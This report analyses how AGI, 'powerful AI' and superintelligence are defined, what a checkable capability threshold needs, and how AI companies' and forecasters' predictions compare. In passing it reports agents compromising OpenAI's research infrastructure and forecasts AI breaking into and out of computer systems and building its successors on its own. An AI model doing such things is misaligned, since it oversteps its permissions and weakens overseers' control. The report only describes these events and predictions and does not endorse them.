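# Predicted capabilities of advanced AI and the missing thresholds for recognising them

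## What would a clear threshold for an AI capability look like?

Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, is AI that matches or exceeds humans across a wide range of tasks. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans in most or all cognitive work. Companies spend heavily on building such systems and forecasters predict when they will arrive, but people disagree about which tasks count, which humans to compare the AI with and how wide the range of tasks must be. When OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, released its model GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it suggested that AGI had arrived or was close. Two weeks later, Musser (2026), in *AI labs are claiming “AGI” is imminent*, pointed out that AI had met some older definitions of AGI years before but still lacked abilities that other definitions treat as essential.

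A threshold would settle such a dispute. It is a stated level of capability, with a way to tell whether a system has reached it. In a driving test, for example, the examiner sets a route, counts faults and fails anyone who makes too many, and two examiners will mostly agree on the result. The phrase "good driver" has no such procedure. A definition that specifies what to measure, how to measure it and what result counts is called an operational definition.

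### The basic terms

A capability is what an AI system can do when someone uses it well, as distinct from what people use it for or what effects follow. A model that can translate Portuguese contracts has that capability even if nobody ever gives it one to translate. A single success does not establish a capability. The technical paper *The Master Key Hypothesis* (2026) counts a capability as present only if the model's average score on a chosen metric, taken over many similar questions and many phrasings of them, stays significantly above a baseline and holds up under small changes of wording. It also separates latent capabilities, which the right prompt can bring out, from absent ones, which need further training. A single failure is weak evidence that a capability is missing, because *Data and Evaluation Closed-Loop for Model Capability Enhancement* (2026) lists other possible causes,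 including an unclear question and a scoring program that misreads the answer.

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule, which researchers use to compare systems. GAIA, for example, has 466 tasks at three levels of difficulty. They are the kind of tasks one might give an assistant, such as finding a fact by browsing the web and reading a file.

The score also depends on the harness, the software that gives the model memory, tools and repeated attempts. *Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested five models on the same GAIA tasks with three harnesses: one in which the model alternates between thinking and acting, one that divides the work between a planner, an actor and a reviewer, and one in which the model writes a complete plan before using any tools. Changing the harness moved the accuracy of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 on the harder tasks by 28 percentage points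 when runs spoiled by a software fault were excluded, and by 14 points when they were counted as failures. The simplest harness also had somewhat different tools. For OpenAI's GPT-5.5, the gap was only about 4 to 6 points. The size of the effect is therefore uncertain and varies by model, but a score is incomplete without a description of the harness.

A human baseline is the measured performance of a stated group of people on the same tasks. If twenty nurses answer a hundred questions about drug doses and average 82 correct, then 82 is the baseline for nurses like them under those conditions. Benchmark reports often leave the conditions out. *HumanVQA* (2026) includes an audit of 101 reports on benchmarks for models that interpret images. Of these, 49 gave a human baseline, and only one of the 49 stated a time limit for the people. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a reporting standard, asks developers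 to report the number of participants, their qualifications, the recruitment method, the test conditions and the resources participants could consult.

A benchmark is saturated when leading systems all score so high that their scores no longer show which is better. If three systems get 97, 98 and 98 questions right out of a hundred, the difference may come down to one badly worded question. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation RAND, says that leading benchmarks often reach this point within two years of release. Language models largely drafted the report, and the researchers then checked it.

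### Where the term AGI came from

The earliest known use of the term "artificial general intelligence" is in a paper about arms races, *Nanotechnology and International Security* (Gubrud, 1997). Gubrud used it for systems that "rival or surpass the human brain in complexity and speed" and that could replace people in nearly any industrial or military operation, from running a mine to planning a battle.

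The term used today arose separately, around 2002, when the researchers Ben Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin were editing a book on AI with broad abilities. Its working title was "Real AI", and Goertzel asked friends for something less provocative. Shane Legg, later a co-founder of DeepMind, suggested "artificial general intelligence". In *Who coined the term “AGI”?*, Goertzel explains that the editors decided against "strong AI" because it implied that everybody else's work was weak, and because philosophers already used it for the claim that a machine that behaves as if it has a mind really has one. He learned of Gubrud's paper only some years later.

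Goertzel contrasted "artificial general intelligence" with "narrow AI", or systems that do one thing, as IBM's *What is artificial general intelligence (AGI)?* recounts. The obvious example was Deep Blue, the chess computer that beat Garry Kasparov. In Scientific American's *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell describes the new term as an attempt to pull the field back to its original goal. The term had no defined endpoint, and didn't need one as the name of a research direction. Goertzel concedes that no real intelligence is totally general, and he told Musser that the human level is "an arbitrary point". The missing endpoint became a problem later, when companies and forecasters began to treat AGI as something to be reached by a particular date.

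### Seven things to settle

Anyone who wants a threshold that other people can check has to settle seven things.

1. Which tasks. The list has to exist before anyone sees results. Otherwise, as Aguilera Briones (2026), in *Definitional alignment before capability alignment*, argues, the person making the claim can choose tasks the system already does well.
2. Compared with which people. Humans differ in education, culture and access to tools, so "human-level" has no fixed reference point, an objection that *The Relativity of AGI* (2026) presses. The median adult, a well-educated adult and a specialist give three different thresholds.
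3. At what success rate. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), a Chinese commentary on why people still hesitate to call GPT-6 AGI, puts the model's independent working time at 12 hours if it need succeed only half the time and at 70 minutes if it must succeed four times in five. The figures are second-hand, but they give an idea of how much can hang on this one choice.
4. At what cost and speed. In late 2024 OpenAI's o3 model solved puzzles from ARC-AGI, a benchmark of coloured grids, at about $30 per task in one setting and about $3,000 in another, by the estimate that Science News' *As AI advances, the meaning of artificial general intelligence remains murky* reported.
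5. With what tools and help. This covers the harness, and also any person who corrects the system along the way. The people in the comparison need the same treatment: an accountant with a spreadsheet is a different baseline from an accountant without one.
6. Who judges. OpenAI helped to fund FrontierMath, a benchmark of very hard mathematics problems, and had access to its test data while developing o3, as Science News noted. The score may have been perfectly sound, but outsiders had a reason to doubt it.
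7. By what date. The first six make a threshold. The seventh turns it into a prediction that can fail.

An invented example shows all seven together. By 31 December 2027, an AI system translates 100 Portuguese commercial contracts into English. A translators' association picks the contracts after the developer has released the system, and has translators with at least five years' experience translate the same contracts. Reviewers who do not know who produced each translation accept at least as many of the system's as of the translators'. The system can use the web and dictionaries, but no human corrects its work. It costs at most a tenth of the usual fee and takes at most a day per contract. The association publishes the verdict. Readers could object to nearly every one of these choices (a tenth of the fee is arbitrary, and contracts do not test literary translation), but they would be objecting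 to something definite, and by 1 January 2028 they would know whether a system had met the threshold.

### OpenAI's charter as a worked example

OpenAI's 2018 *Charter* defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work". This is one of the most influential definitions of AGI, and it is more specific than its critics sometimes suggest. It refers to paid work rather than puzzles or conversation, and it requires systems to outperform people, whereas many other definitions require only human-level performance.

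"Economically valuable work" limits which tasks count, but "most" could mean most tasks, most occupations, most workers or most wages. In a country with ten occupations, for example, six kinds of office job might employ three million people and four kinds of manual job seven million. A system that beats people at all six office jobs would outperform humans in most occupations, but those occupations employ only 30% of workers. Sarma and colleagues identify the same gap.

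The comparison group is also unclear. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) notes that "humans" in company definitions, including OpenAI's, could mean the best person at each task, a person picked at random or an average over everybody. The charter is most naturally read as referring to the worker who now does the job, which narrows the group but still includes both trainees and veterans. Similarly, "highly autonomous" only partly specifies what tools and help a system may have. It rules out a system that needs a person at every step but doesn't settle whether a weekly check by a supervisor is too much.

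The definition leaves the other four points almost entirely open. "Outperform" sets no success rate, so a bookkeeping system could be better than people on average and still make one ruinous mistake a month. There is no cost limit either, so a system that did the books well at a hundred times a bookkeeper's salary would meet the definition. OpenAI doesn't name a judge or give a date, saying only that the timeline "remains uncertain". Aguilera Briones, who graded definitions of AGI on five criteria for use as public standards, rated this one "partial" on all five and listed occupations, quality, supervision, cost and time as unsettled. Nobody else has repeated the scoring yet, but the definition's wording supports it.

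A few words can narrow some of these gaps. *AGI*, a briefing from METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, defines AGI as AI that can do nearly all work not requiring a body as well as an expert would, including difficult projects that last for months. This definition excludes physical work such as plumbing and uses experts as the comparison, but it doesn't specify a success rate, a price or who would judge.

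Aguilera Briones accepts that a definition can be loose if it is only meant to give people a shared vocabulary, and can produce false alarms if it is meant to trigger precautions early, but a definition meant to produce a public verdict must be exact. OpenAI's charter uses its definition of AGI to state the company's purpose, which doesn't require a test, but also to set the terms of a promise. OpenAI promised to stop competing with, and start assisting, any safety-conscious project that came close to building AGI before it did. The charter gave as a typical trigger "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". Applying that trigger would mean estimating the odds of reaching a threshold that the company had not specified. *Our principles* (Altman, 2026) restated OpenAI's mission in April 2026, again in terms of AGI, and did not define it.

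### Ambiguous terms and vague terms

Such phrases have two faults, ambiguity and vagueness, which need different repairs. An ambiguous term has several meanings. "Bank", for example, can mean a place for money or the side of a river. A vague term may have only one meaning but no sharp boundary. Everyone knows what "tall" means, for example, but no one can name the height at which it begins.

OpenAI has used "AGI" in at least two senses. Its charter gives one, and *Our vision for the future of AGI* gives another, AI systems "generally smarter than humans", which does not mention work. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song, Szegedy and colleagues, 2025) reserves the term for human-level cognitive ability and uses "Replacement AI" for systems that do almost all tasks, including physical ones, better and more cheaply than people. Uses of the term also differ in whether they emphasise breadth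 or level of ability. A pocket calculator is superhuman but narrow, while the first large language models were broad but not very good. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google, who cares about breadth, told Musser that AGI arrived with those models. Joscha Bach, another AGI researcher, would apply the term only to a system that learns far more from far less reading. The two could agree on every test result and still disagree about whether AGI has arrived, so it would help them to use a separate term for each idea.

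Each of these senses is also vague, so choosing one is not enough to set a threshold. Suppose everyone accepts the charter's meaning, measures work by wages, and agrees that AI outperforms people at work that earns 48 per cent of all wages. Strictly, that is not "most", but few people would think the world had changed when the figure reached 51. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had this kind of difficulty in mind when he said in a 2024 interview, quoted in Scientific American, that he and his interviewer would probably not agree on the month or even the year of AGI's arrival. To remove the vagueness, people have to agree on a line, as they do with the age of majority, though any such line is a little arbitrary. Uneven ability makes the line harder to place, since a system can be far past it on some tasks and far short of it on others.

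### Capability, deployment and social change

A prediction can also be ambiguous about which event it refers to, even when it defines the system clearly. Sarma and colleagues divide the arrival of an advanced AI into three stages. Capability existence is when a system with the capability first exists anywhere, probably inside the company that built it. Operational deployment is when people have built the capability into widely used products or ways of working. Societal transformation onset is when the effects on productivity, jobs, national security or relations between states become measurable at a significant scale.

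The gaps between the stages can be long. Electricity raised productivity across American manufacturing only two to four decades after factories first adopted it. AI may move faster, because companies can distribute software almost at once (ChatGPT had 100 million users within two months) and because a capable enough system might help with its own adoption. RAND's researchers therefore advise against using past lags to forecast AI's progress through the stages.

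In their example, an AI researcher predicts AGI by 2030 and an economist predicts no major effect on labour until 2045. Both can be right, even though they would seem to disagree if a newspaper printed their predictions side by side, because the researcher is predicting when the first stage will happen and the economist when the third will. If a system appeared in a laboratory in 2029 and employment barely changed for fifteen years, both predictions would be correct.

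In practice the stages are harder to separate than in the example. RAND's researchers doubt that laboratory tests can always establish broad, real-world capabilities. Aguilera Briones makes a similar point about economic definitions, since it is hard to settle whether AI could feasibly do most jobs until employers have tried. Under the charter's definition, then, much of the evidence for the first stage might appear only during the second. Agreeing on stages and definitions would not end the argument over dates either. Sarma and colleagues find that people with similar training, in the same organisations and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions about when AGI will come.

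## What do AI companies say is coming?

Between them, the companies that build the most capable AI systems have published predictions of AI that works alone for days, does any job a person could do at a computer, outperforms leading experts, makes scientific discoveries and takes over the development of better AI. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described the system it predicts at length but usually hedged about the date, while OpenAI has named specific months but described the systems in only a few words.

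### Powerful AI, property by property

The most detailed description comes from *Machines of Loving Grace*, a 2024 essay by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, on the good that AI could do. Amodei rejected "AGI" as an imprecise term loaded with hype and wrote "powerful AI" instead. His forecasts about disease and poverty cover the five to ten years after powerful AI arrives, so its definition determines when that period begins. He listed six properties.

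The predicted system would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields, including biology, programming, mathematics, engineering and writing. It could, for example, prove unsolved theorems or write extremely good novels. There is no Nobel Prize for programming, mathematics or engineering, so the comparison must mean something like "a person at the very top of the field". The theorem example is easier to check than the novel example, because a proof is either right or wrong, while readers would disagree about whether a novel was extremely good.

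The system Amodei describes has the same interfaces as a person working remotely: text, audio, video, mouse, keyboard and the internet. It uses them to order materials, direct experiments, give people instructions or make videos, always with more skill than the most capable humans. This covers nearly any job someone could do from home. The bar is very high because Amodei requires superior skill in all these tasks, although he requires superior intelligence only in most fields. A system that outperformed every mathematician but edited video only as well as a competent amateur would not qualify.

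The AI Amodei describes works autonomously on tasks that take hours, days or weeks, "in the way a smart employee would", and asks for clarification when necessary. Amodei doesn't say how often it may ask or how often it must succeed. A system that finished a three-week project half the time might fit the description, depending on what one expects of a smart employee.

Powerful AI has no body, but it can control robots and laboratory equipment through a computer, and in theory could design its own. The definition includes robots only as something the system operates, so AI could meet it even if no robot could fix a sink.

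Amodei wrote that the computers used to train the model could run millions of copies of it, each absorbing information and acting at roughly 10 to 100 times human speed. He noted that AI systems in 2024 could already read a page in a couple of seconds and write one in about twenty, so the speed was hardly a prediction. The number of copies was a prediction, based on the size of the computer clusters that companies expected to have by about 2027. That number depends on the hardware as much as on the model. A company that trained the same model more slowly, on a tenth of the chips, could run only a tenth as many copies on them.

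Finally, the copies can work on separate tasks or collaborate as people do, perhaps with groups specialised for particular work. Amodei sums up the list as a "country of geniuses in a datacenter".

Amodei counts learning among the components of intelligence in a footnote, but none of his six properties requires a system to learn on the job and be better at its work after three months than on the first day, as any employer would expect of a person.

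Amodei has kept the list but enlarged the metaphor. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, he repeated the six properties and asked readers to imagine 50 million people, each "much more capable than any Nobel Prize winner, statesman, or technologist". In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he made it 100 million geniuses, with 10 million assigned to military strategy and another 10 million to making drones. These are illustrations, but someone who treated them as the threshold would wait for a much larger event than the one the list describes.

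### How the date of powerful AI changed

In the 2024 essay, Amodei thought powerful AI "could come as early as 2026" but could also take much longer. On 6 March 2025, Anthropic (2025) sent recommendations to the White House's Office of Science and Technology Policy, which had asked for advice on a national AI plan. In its public summary, Anthropic cited the essay and wrote that "we expect powerful AI systems will emerge in late 2026 or early 2027". Anthropic now expected powerful AI around the earliest date Amodei had considered possible.

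Anthropic also made the target easier to meet. Its summary described abilities "matching or exceeding" those of Nobel Prize winners, whereas Amodei had described a system smarter than they are. The summary omitted writing from the list of fields, dropped the comparison to the most capable humans at computer work, and didn't mention the millions of copies, their speed or their cooperation. A system could therefore meet the description Anthropic gave the government but fall well short of the one in the essay, and people who disagreed about whether it qualified could both cite Anthropic.

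In *The Adolescence of Technology*, published in January 2026 (Fortune, 2026), Amodei returned to the full list and replaced the firm date with a hedged one. He wrote that powerful AI "could be as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further. He saw a decent chance of it within one to two years and a very strong chance within the next few. The early end of the one-to-two-year range, January 2027, is about the end of the window Anthropic had expected. Later in 2026, in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he made the prediction conditional, writing that powerful AI is likely if the scaling laws continue "for only a year or two longer". Scaling laws are the observed pattern that AI systems improve predictably as developers train them with more computing power.

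Amodei bases his argument for an early date on that regularity and on a feedback loop. Three years before the January essay, he wrote, AI struggled with primary-school arithmetic, and by 2026 some of the strongest engineers he knew had handed nearly all their coding to it. He said AI was writing much of Anthropic's code, which sped up work on the next models, and that within one to two years a generation of AI might build its successor by itself. He expects AI to disrupt half of entry-level white-collar jobs over one to five years, but thinks AI more capable than everyone could exist before much of that disruption has happened.

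The trend is real, but it doesn't define the missing parts of the threshold. The 2026 wordings also give no latest date for powerful AI to arrive, so if it had not appeared by 2032, Amodei could fairly say that he had allowed for that.

### OpenAI's intern and researcher

OpenAI's best-known predictions use job titles to describe future AI systems. In an October 2025 post, reproduced in *Bluesky Thread* (Kellogg, 2025), Sam Altman announced two internal goals. The first was "an automated AI research intern" by September 2026, running on hundreds of thousands of GPUs, the chips that train and run AI models. The second was "a true automated AI researcher" by March 2028. Altman added that "we may totally fail at this goal".

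Human interns range from students who need constant help to people who could already run a project, so the word "intern" alone doesn't set a standard for what the system must do. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, was a little more specific about the researcher. TechCrunch's *Sam Altman says OpenAI will have a 'legitimate AI researcher' by 2028* quotes him describing a "system capable of autonomously delivering on larger research projects". The Decoder reported the same plan as a fully autonomous researcher able to run independent projects.

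OpenAI has since kept the date but changed its description of the automated researcher. In *Built for broad benefit* (June 2026), Altman and Pachocki wrote that by March 2028 OpenAI "may have a significant fraction" of its research done by AI systems "in tandem with our own researchers". The Decoder's *OpenAI now says "entirely automating everything is not the future we want"* read this as a retreat from full autonomy and left open whether the reasons were technical or social. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (September 2026) again gave March 2028 as the date for an automated AI researcher, now one working "under human supervision".

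The same system could meet some of these versions and not others. Suppose that in March 2028 AI designs and runs most of OpenAI's experiments, but staff choose the questions and step in every few hours. The system would not meet the October 2025 description, which required autonomy, but it would meet the other two.

The meaning of "a significant fraction of our research" also depends on what is counted, which OpenAI has not specified. In the September post, OpenAI reported that by mid-August its research organisation was using 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. (An agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by itself, and an agent-workday is eight hours of one running.) Agents therefore already accounted for about three quarters of the hours worked, nineteen months before the deadline. But they did very little of the work of deciding what to study, since high-level planning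 made up only a minimal share of what they wrote.

In the same September post, OpenAI also defined the intern as a system that can carry out "well-defined research tasks under human direction", including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. It said that, by its own measurements, it had reached this goal. "Under human direction" allows a good deal of help. Over the previous six months, more than half of the agents' successful tasks in the four-to-eight-hour range had needed at least one human intervention. The definition omits the GPU figure from Altman's post.

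OpenAI's dates are goals as well as predictions, so its own choices affect whether it meets them. Pachocki (2026) explains in *An Alien Mind* that OpenAI could make its models better at mathematics research with more effort but gives priority to automating AI research. OpenAI could also choose to slow down. Pachocki hopes voluntary slowdowns will become common until companies share safety standards, and OpenAI stopped some training for two weeks in summer 2026 after agents compromised its research infrastructure. If March 2028 passes without an automated researcher, outsiders may find it hard to tell whether OpenAI was unable to build one or chose not to.

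Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that then do the same, underlies both goals. Pachocki thinks the current speed of progress could continue into this stage, and he expects AI to increasingly drive its own development over the next few years if development stays on its present path. Altman and Pachocki had already written in June that AI doing AI research would determine the pace of progress "within the next few years". OpenAI says that it doesn't yet know how to reach full self-improvement safely, and that being able to build such a system would not be a reason to hurry.

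### A percentile from Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, describes future AI by statistical comparison with people, whereas Anthropic refers to Nobel Prizes and OpenAI to job titles. In a 2025 paper on technical AGI safety, DeepMind researchers planned for AI that performs at least as well as the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks, which is one level on a scale DeepMind had published earlier. They were highly uncertain about timing but found it plausible that such systems would exist by 2030.

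A percentile is easier to turn into a test than a Nobel Prize, because researchers can recruit skilled people, give them the task and rank the results. It is also a lower standard. If a country has 50,000 working biologists, 500 of them are in the top 1 per cent, and hardly any of those will win a Nobel Prize. The phrase "a wide range" still leaves the choice of tasks open.

DeepMind's researchers saw no fundamental obstacle that would hold AI at the human level, and they did not expect progress to end there. They considered it plausible that AI would speed up its own improvement once it could do research. All three companies agree on this last point, though they describe the system that would start the process quite differently.

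### Discoveries

In *AI progress and recommendations* (November 2025), OpenAI expected AI to be capable of "very small discoveries" in 2026 and was "pretty confident" that in 2028 and beyond there would be systems that could make more significant ones. It gave no example of either, so it is unclear whether a slightly better catalyst that saved a manufacturer a fortune would count as small. OpenAI also expected AI to "soon" do tasks that take a person days or weeks, up from a little over an hour in software engineering at the time.

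Amodei's prediction for biology is closer to being countable. He estimates that more than half of the field's progress comes from major discoveries made about once a year, usually new tools or techniques such as the gene-editing method CRISPR. He thinks the rate of these discoveries could rise tenfold or more with many more talented researchers, and that powerful AI would supply that talent.

Amodei points out that the same few people make major discoveries repeatedly, which suggests that skill matters more than luck. Biologists also took about 25 years to realise that a known part of the bacterial immune system could be used to edit genes in general, so cleverer researchers might have developed CRISPR gene editing much sooner. He accepts that intelligence can't speed up everything, because cells grow at their own pace, some data don't exist yet, and clinical trials take years. Counting ten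 major discoveries a year would require someone to decide which discoveries were major, and the count would start only after people had agreed that powerful AI was here.

### Hacking, weapons and uneven ability

Predictions about dangerous skills are more urgent and even less exact. Pachocki wrote in September 2026 that AI models "are becoming superhuman" at breaking in and out of computer systems, and that agents will be able to get into all but the most secure infrastructure. He also listed engineered pathogens among the risks from technologies that AI might enable. Amodei believes that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview already poses the cyber risk, and that biological risks may soon follow, with serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps soon after. Both warn of harm without describing the skills that would produce it. Companies define such skills more precisely in their internal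 safety rules.

Pachocki and Amodei disagree about how evenly AI improves, which affects every prediction of this kind. Amodei grants that AI's strengths and weaknesses differ from people's, but believes that AI is advancing "fairly uniformly along every dimension", so the unevenness may not matter in the end. Pachocki writes that current training methods generally improve easily measured abilities faster than those that are hard to measure. He concludes that AI can become very useful or very dangerous without matching every human ability, as long as it surpasses enough of them.

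If Amodei is right, a definition that requires excellence in most fields will work well enough, because a system will reach that level in most fields at about the same time. If Pachocki is right, a system could transform computer security or AI research years before it wrote a good novel, and anyone waiting for powerful AI as Amodei defines it would be late to notice. Pachocki's claim about training is more specific, and it concerns methods that OpenAI uses every day. Amodei's claim rests on a broad trend in measurable skills, which are the ones Pachocki says improve fastest.

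### What companies mean by superintelligence

OpenAI has used "superintelligence" in several ways. In 2023 its leaders applied the word to systems dramatically more capable than even AGI. They thought it conceivable that within ten years AI would exceed expert skill in most domains and carry out as much productive activity as one of the largest corporations. OpenAI has also written of AI that outperforms the smartest humans "even when they are assisted by AI". This comparison is odd because a person with an AI assistant could accept its answers, so the same AI working alone would do better only if the person made the results worse.

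OpenAI's tone about timing has also varied. According to TechCrunch, Pachocki thought in October 2025 that superintelligence could be less than a decade away. TechRadar compared an earlier statement by Altman, that humanity was "close to building digital superintelligence", with the principles he published in April 2026, and found that the language had "softened significantly". In the principles, Altman was more concerned with whether a handful of companies would control superintelligence or people everywhere would share it.

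By the end of November 2026, OpenAI was treating superintelligence as a matter of degree. Its *People must remain in control of the future*, by Altman and his co-founder Greg Brockman, argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Downes (2026) quotes their two principles in a commentary with the same title. There should be "evolving limits on how smart superintelligence becomes", and companies must demonstrate sufficient safeguards before they go beyond "successive capability thresholds". Downes, who writes about learning and technology, considers this a fancy way of saying that there are no limits.

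That may be too harsh, since Altman and Brockman did refer to a measure called perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text (lower is better). But a limit "relative to people" also requires measuring people on the same scale, and perplexity alone doesn't show how far a model is ahead of a person at running a company or designing a virus.

Microsoft uses "superintelligence" to describe a purpose. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Warns of ‘Potentially Catastrophic’ Superintelligence Risks* reports that, days after OpenAI's post of November 2025, Microsoft announced a superintelligence team under Mustafa Suleyman. The team would pursue "humanist superintelligence", meaning advanced capabilities built to serve people and humanity. A modest system could serve people too. According to the same article, Meta renamed its AI research arm to emphasise superintelligence. Meta can use that name without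 a threshold for deciding whether it has built a superintelligent system.

The meaning of "AGI" has begun to shift in the same direction. In June 2026, one of OpenAI's three main goals was to give everyone on Earth "a personal AGI". This is closer to a product that each customer has than to the AGI described in the company's charter.

### The predictions side by side

Where a company has changed its wording, the table gives the current version, along with any older versions that differ in substance. The last column shows which parts of a checkable prediction each entry at least partly specifies. There are seven: tasks, people, success rate, cost and speed, tools and help, judge, and date.

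| Capability | Who said it, and when | Predicted date | Parts at least partly settled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tasks that take a person days or weeks | OpenAI, November 2025 | "Soon" | Tasks |
| Any work done at a computer, better than the most capable humans | Amodei, January 2026 | One to two years, or considerably longer | Tasks, people, speed, tools and help |
| Smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields | Amodei, January 2026 | One to two years, or considerably longer | Tasks, people |
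| Matching or exceeding Nobel Prize winners in most disciplines | Anthropic, March 2025 | Late 2026 or early 2027 | Tasks, people, tools and help, date |
| Equal to the top 1 per cent of skilled adults at many non-physical tasks | Google DeepMind, 2025 | Plausibly by 2030 | Tasks, people, date |
| Automated AI research intern | OpenAI, goal set October 2025, defined September 2026 | September 2026 | Tasks, help, judge (OpenAI itself), date |
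| Automated AI researcher under human supervision | OpenAI, September 2026 | March 2028 | Help, date |
| AI that builds the next generation by itself | Amodei, January 2026 | Possibly one to two years | Help |
| Scientific discoveries | OpenAI, November 2025 | Very small in 2026, more significant from 2028 | Date |
| Major discoveries in biology at ten times the present rate | Amodei, 2024 | After powerful AI arrives | Tasks |
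| Learning on the job | Amodei, 2024, as a component of intelligence | None of its own | None |
| Superhuman hacking | Pachocki, September 2026 | Already emerging | Tasks, people |
| Biological risks | Amodei, 2026 | "May soon follow" | None |
| Controlling robots and laboratory equipment | Amodei, January 2026 | With powerful AI | Tools |
| Superintelligence | Pachocki, in TechCrunch, October 2025 | Possibly in less than a decade | Date |

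No row in the table includes a success rate or a price. The research intern is the only entry with a judge, which is the company that built it. The firmest date is March 2028, for a system that OpenAI has described in three different ways. Amodei describes powerful AI much more fully, but his date could be pushed back indefinitely.

OpenAI could still make its prediction testable before the deadline. It would have to publish the share of research it has in mind and how it will measure that share, and name someone outside the company to check the result.

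## What milestones do forecasters predict, and how much does the definition move the date?

A company can predict AGI without defining it, but anyone who asks hundreds of people to forecast the same event has to define that event. Forecasters' milestones are therefore more exact than most of the companies', but the dates people give for them still range from 2027 to 2116. Differences between the milestones explain some of that spread. The wording of the questions and disagreement among respondents explain a good deal more.

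### Every task or every occupation

The widest gap comes from the largest survey of AI researchers, *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Its 2,778 respondents, questioned in autumn 2023, had all published in one of six leading AI venues within the previous year.

Of these researchers, 1,714 gave dates for high-level machine intelligence, or HLMI. Grace and colleagues defined it as the point "when unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers", and told respondents to think "feasibility, not adoption". Respondents also had to leave out tasks for which being human is an advantage in itself, such as serving on a jury, and to assume that science would continue without major disruption.

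774 researchers answered a separate question about the full automation of labour. An occupation counts as fully automatable when unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and full automation arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exception and the instruction about feasibility also applied to this question.

Each researcher gave three pairs of a year and a probability, for example a 10 per cent chance by 2030, 50 per cent by 2045 and 90 per cent by 2090. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three points and then averaged the curves. The averaged curve for HLMI gives a 10 per cent chance by 2027 and a 50 per cent chance by 2047. For full automation, the chance reaches 10 per cent in 2037 and 50 per cent in 2116.

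The researchers' dates are in the wrong order, with full automation 69 years after HLMI. HLMI means that machines can do every task better and more cheaply than people, and every occupation is made up of tasks. A plumber's work, for example, includes finding a leak, cutting a pipe and writing an invoice. HLMI therefore seems to bring full automation with it, or at least to put it very close. Full automation might even come first, since some tasks belong to no occupation.

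The gap appears in other years' surveys too. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) reports the first survey in the series, which drew 352 responses in 2016 and put full automation 122 years away, also decades after HLMI. The 2022 survey put full automation in 2164 and HLMI in 2060.

Grace and colleagues say they don't know the cause, but they list some candidates. Only the HLMI question told people to assume that science would continue undisturbed, so those answering the other question may have allowed for wars or bans. That could explain a few very late answers, but is unlikely to explain a gap of seven decades on average. Respondents may also have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" and of mental work when they read "tasks". That explanation fits poorly with their answers when asked for an occupation that would be among the last to become automatable. The most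 common category was computer and mathematical work, followed by science.

Two other explanations look stronger. Before giving a date for full automation, respondents had to consider truck drivers, surgeons, retail salespeople and AI researchers one at a time, and then think of a job that would take longest to automate. Someone who has just pictured a surgeon at work may find it harder to imagine that every job could be automated. Some respondents may also have answered about adoption despite the instruction, a mistake that even professional analysts seem to have made. Sarma and colleagues at RAND write that the full-automation estimate "requires not just capability but also economic deployment", which the question expressly ruled out.

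Other answers in the survey also make 2116 look odd. Researchers predicted when AI would be able to do 39 separate tasks, including wiring a new house (17 years away) and proving theorems fit for top mathematics journals (22 years). The list doesn't cover all human work, but its latest date was about 2050, for solving a famous open problem in mathematics (27 years). Most of the 69-year gap is probably a framing effect, meaning a difference in answers caused by how the question was asked.

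The HLMI forecasts showed a second framing effect. Half the respondents gave a year for each fixed probability ("by when is there a 50 per cent chance?"), and the other half gave a probability for each fixed year ("how likely is it within 20 years?"). The 50 per cent point was 17 years away for the first group and 34 for the second. The published date of 2047 gives both groups equal weight, because nobody knows which format produces better forecasts.

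An observer could never check every task to confirm HLMI, so in practice they would look for work that people still do better or more cheaply, and conclude that HLMI had arrived if they kept finding none. The absence of robot plumbers would not rule out HLMI if somebody could build them. For the 39 tasks, Grace and colleagues counted a task as feasible if one of the best-resourced laboratories could, if it chose, do it within a year. Deciding whether a laboratory could do so requires engineering judgement as well as a test.

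Other surveys have defined HLMI differently. *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) reports a 2019 survey in which it meant "human-level machine intelligence", reached when machines can collectively perform almost all economically relevant tasks. That standard is easier to meet than one covering every task, but its 50 per cent date was 2060, almost the same as the 2061 and 2060 that respondents gave under the stricter wording in 2016 and 2022. Respondents may have been forecasting very capable AI in general and paying little attention to the exact wording. The AI Futures Project's *Forecast how AI will progress in 2026* defines HLMI as AI better than humans at every cognitive task. The median there was 2030, but the respondents were forecasting enthusiasts with, as the group says, fairly aggressive timelines, so the earlier date can't be attributed to the definition alone.

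Grace's survey appeared in a journal in October 2025, and RAND still called it the most recent large expert survey in early 2026, but its answers are now three years old. Forecasts were already changing quickly when it was conducted, as the predicted HLMI date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys.

### Milestones defined by their consequences

Another approach defines the milestone by AI's effect on the world. Holden Karnofsky of the grant-maker Open Philanthropy popularised the term "transformative AI" for AI that brings about a transition comparable to or larger than the agricultural or industrial revolution. In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, then his colleague, quantified this as software that would speed up the growth of the world economy about tenfold, to 20 or 30 per cent a year, if people used it everywhere it was profitable.

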